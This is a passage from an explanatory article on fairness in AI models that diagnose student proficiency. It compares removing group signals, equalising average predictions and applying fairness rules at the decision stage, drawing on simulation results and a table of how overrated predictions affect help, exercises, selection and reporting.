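| Raise average knowledge | Original | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Raise average knowledge | Group signal removed | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Also reduce an invented measure of disparity | Original | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Also reduce an invented measure of disparity | Group signal removed | 0.96 | 0.53 |

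When the goal was only to raise average knowledge, removing the group signal made no difference, and the slower-learning group ended far behind either way. When the goal also included reducing disparity, the original program sent so much help to the slower-learning group that it overtook the other. Removing the group signal put the slower-learning group behind again, widened the gap from 0.29 to 0.42 and lowered average knowledge from 0.79 to 0.74. The choice of goal affected who got ahead more than the choice of model did.

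A program can also narrow a gap by *levelling down*, which means making the better-off group worse off. Hounzinhin and colleagues tested a program that forced its forecast disparity gap to zero. It narrowed that gap in all 24 settings in which the groups learned differently, but lowered one group's knowledge in 23 of them. It also widened the knowledge gap, from 0.19 to 0.98 in the main setting, because the invented disparity measure did not measure learning.

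They then required each group's average knowledge to be at least as high as under the ordinary program. They prove that if help has the same positive effect on everyone, a program with a fixed amount of help can't narrow the gap in the next round without leaving one group below that level, because any extra help for one group has to come from the other. With 9 to 14 per cent more help, a program aimed at the knowledge gap narrowed it by 0.10 to 0.18, and neither group lost. Simply giving the extra help to the group that was behind worked as well or better.

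These results come from the researchers' own simulation, which included one kind of help and no real students. They show that a smaller predicted gap doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in learning, but a school can't use them to estimate how large either effect would be.

### Should proficiency depend on background?

Supporters of removing group information start from the widely shared principle that a student's diagnosis should not depend on their parents' wealth. Zhang and colleagues add that a network can infer wealth from answers alone and use it as a shortcut, and that acting on such predictions would deepen existing prejudice. Yu and colleagues point out that decisions in education have lasting and cumulative effects, so early mistakes matter more than a bad film recommendation.

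Hounzinhin and colleagues reply that a tutor needs to know where a student stands, including any gap, because the help must address that gap. If a model raised the predictions for students who are behind, a program that offers help when predicted success is low would offer them less help. It would also give them exercises that are too hard and declare skills mastered too early.

The two sides mean different things by independence from background. One meaning is that students with the same answers get the same diagnosis. Plain NeuralCDM is meant to have this property, but a model that uses students' backgrounds violates it. The other meaning is that rich and poor students get the same diagnosis on average, which is the goal of FairCD and of PSCRF's penalty. This is a much stronger demand because it can be met only if the groups are equally proficient or the model misjudges some of them. The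 moral argument about parents' money supports equal diagnoses for equal answers, but it doesn't by itself support equal averages.

Equalising the groups' averages would be right if biased questions caused the whole gap, since the groups' true average proficiencies would then be equal. But equalising averages also removes any real differences. An analyst who knows which questions are biased can avoid this by correcting only those questions.

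Whether overrating a student does harm depends on the decision. Suppose that a poor student has a true 47 per cent chance of answering correctly and the model predicts 55 per cent, as PSCRF roughly did for the group on average:

| Decision | Effect of the higher prediction |
|---|---|
| Offer help if the prediction is below 50 per cent | The student gets no help |
| Choose an exercise that the student has a 70 per cent chance of solving | The exercise is too hard |
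| Select students for an advanced course | The student has a better chance of a place |
| Report the gap between rich and poor to a ministry | The gap looks smaller than it is |

When predictions are used for help, practice and reporting, accurate ones serve disadvantaged pupils better. The plain network on Eedi predicted only 58 per cent of the real gap, so recalibrating it for each group would direct more help to these pupils. It would also lower the predictions for able pupils in that group, but in these uses they would get some practice they may not need rather than lose an opportunity.

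Selection is the one case in the table where overrating helps the disadvantaged student. Zhang and colleagues seem to have it in mind, since they want models to identify strong students from poor families and report that PSCRF usually improves a measure of this. But the measure is computed from answers rather than students, and it gives more weight to finding right answers than to avoiding false predictions of them, so a model can raise it just by predicting more right answers for poor students. A school that wants to admit more of these students can lower the cutoff or reserve places, and parents and teachers can then see and debate the rule. If the adjustment is built into the proficiency estimate, the tutoring program will use the same inflated number to decide who needs help.

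Hounzinhin and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a model that predicts each group accurately and applying the fairness requirement to the decision, by setting a minimum for each group. Such a rule needs group labels, and a wrong label sends extra help to the wrong student. The law may also limit their use. In the European Union, health data, including data on disability, have special protection, and the AI Act treats systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Where labels are missing or prohibited, a program can still give help according to each student's predicted success. More help will then go to the group that is behind, as long as the gap between groups has not been removed from the predictions.
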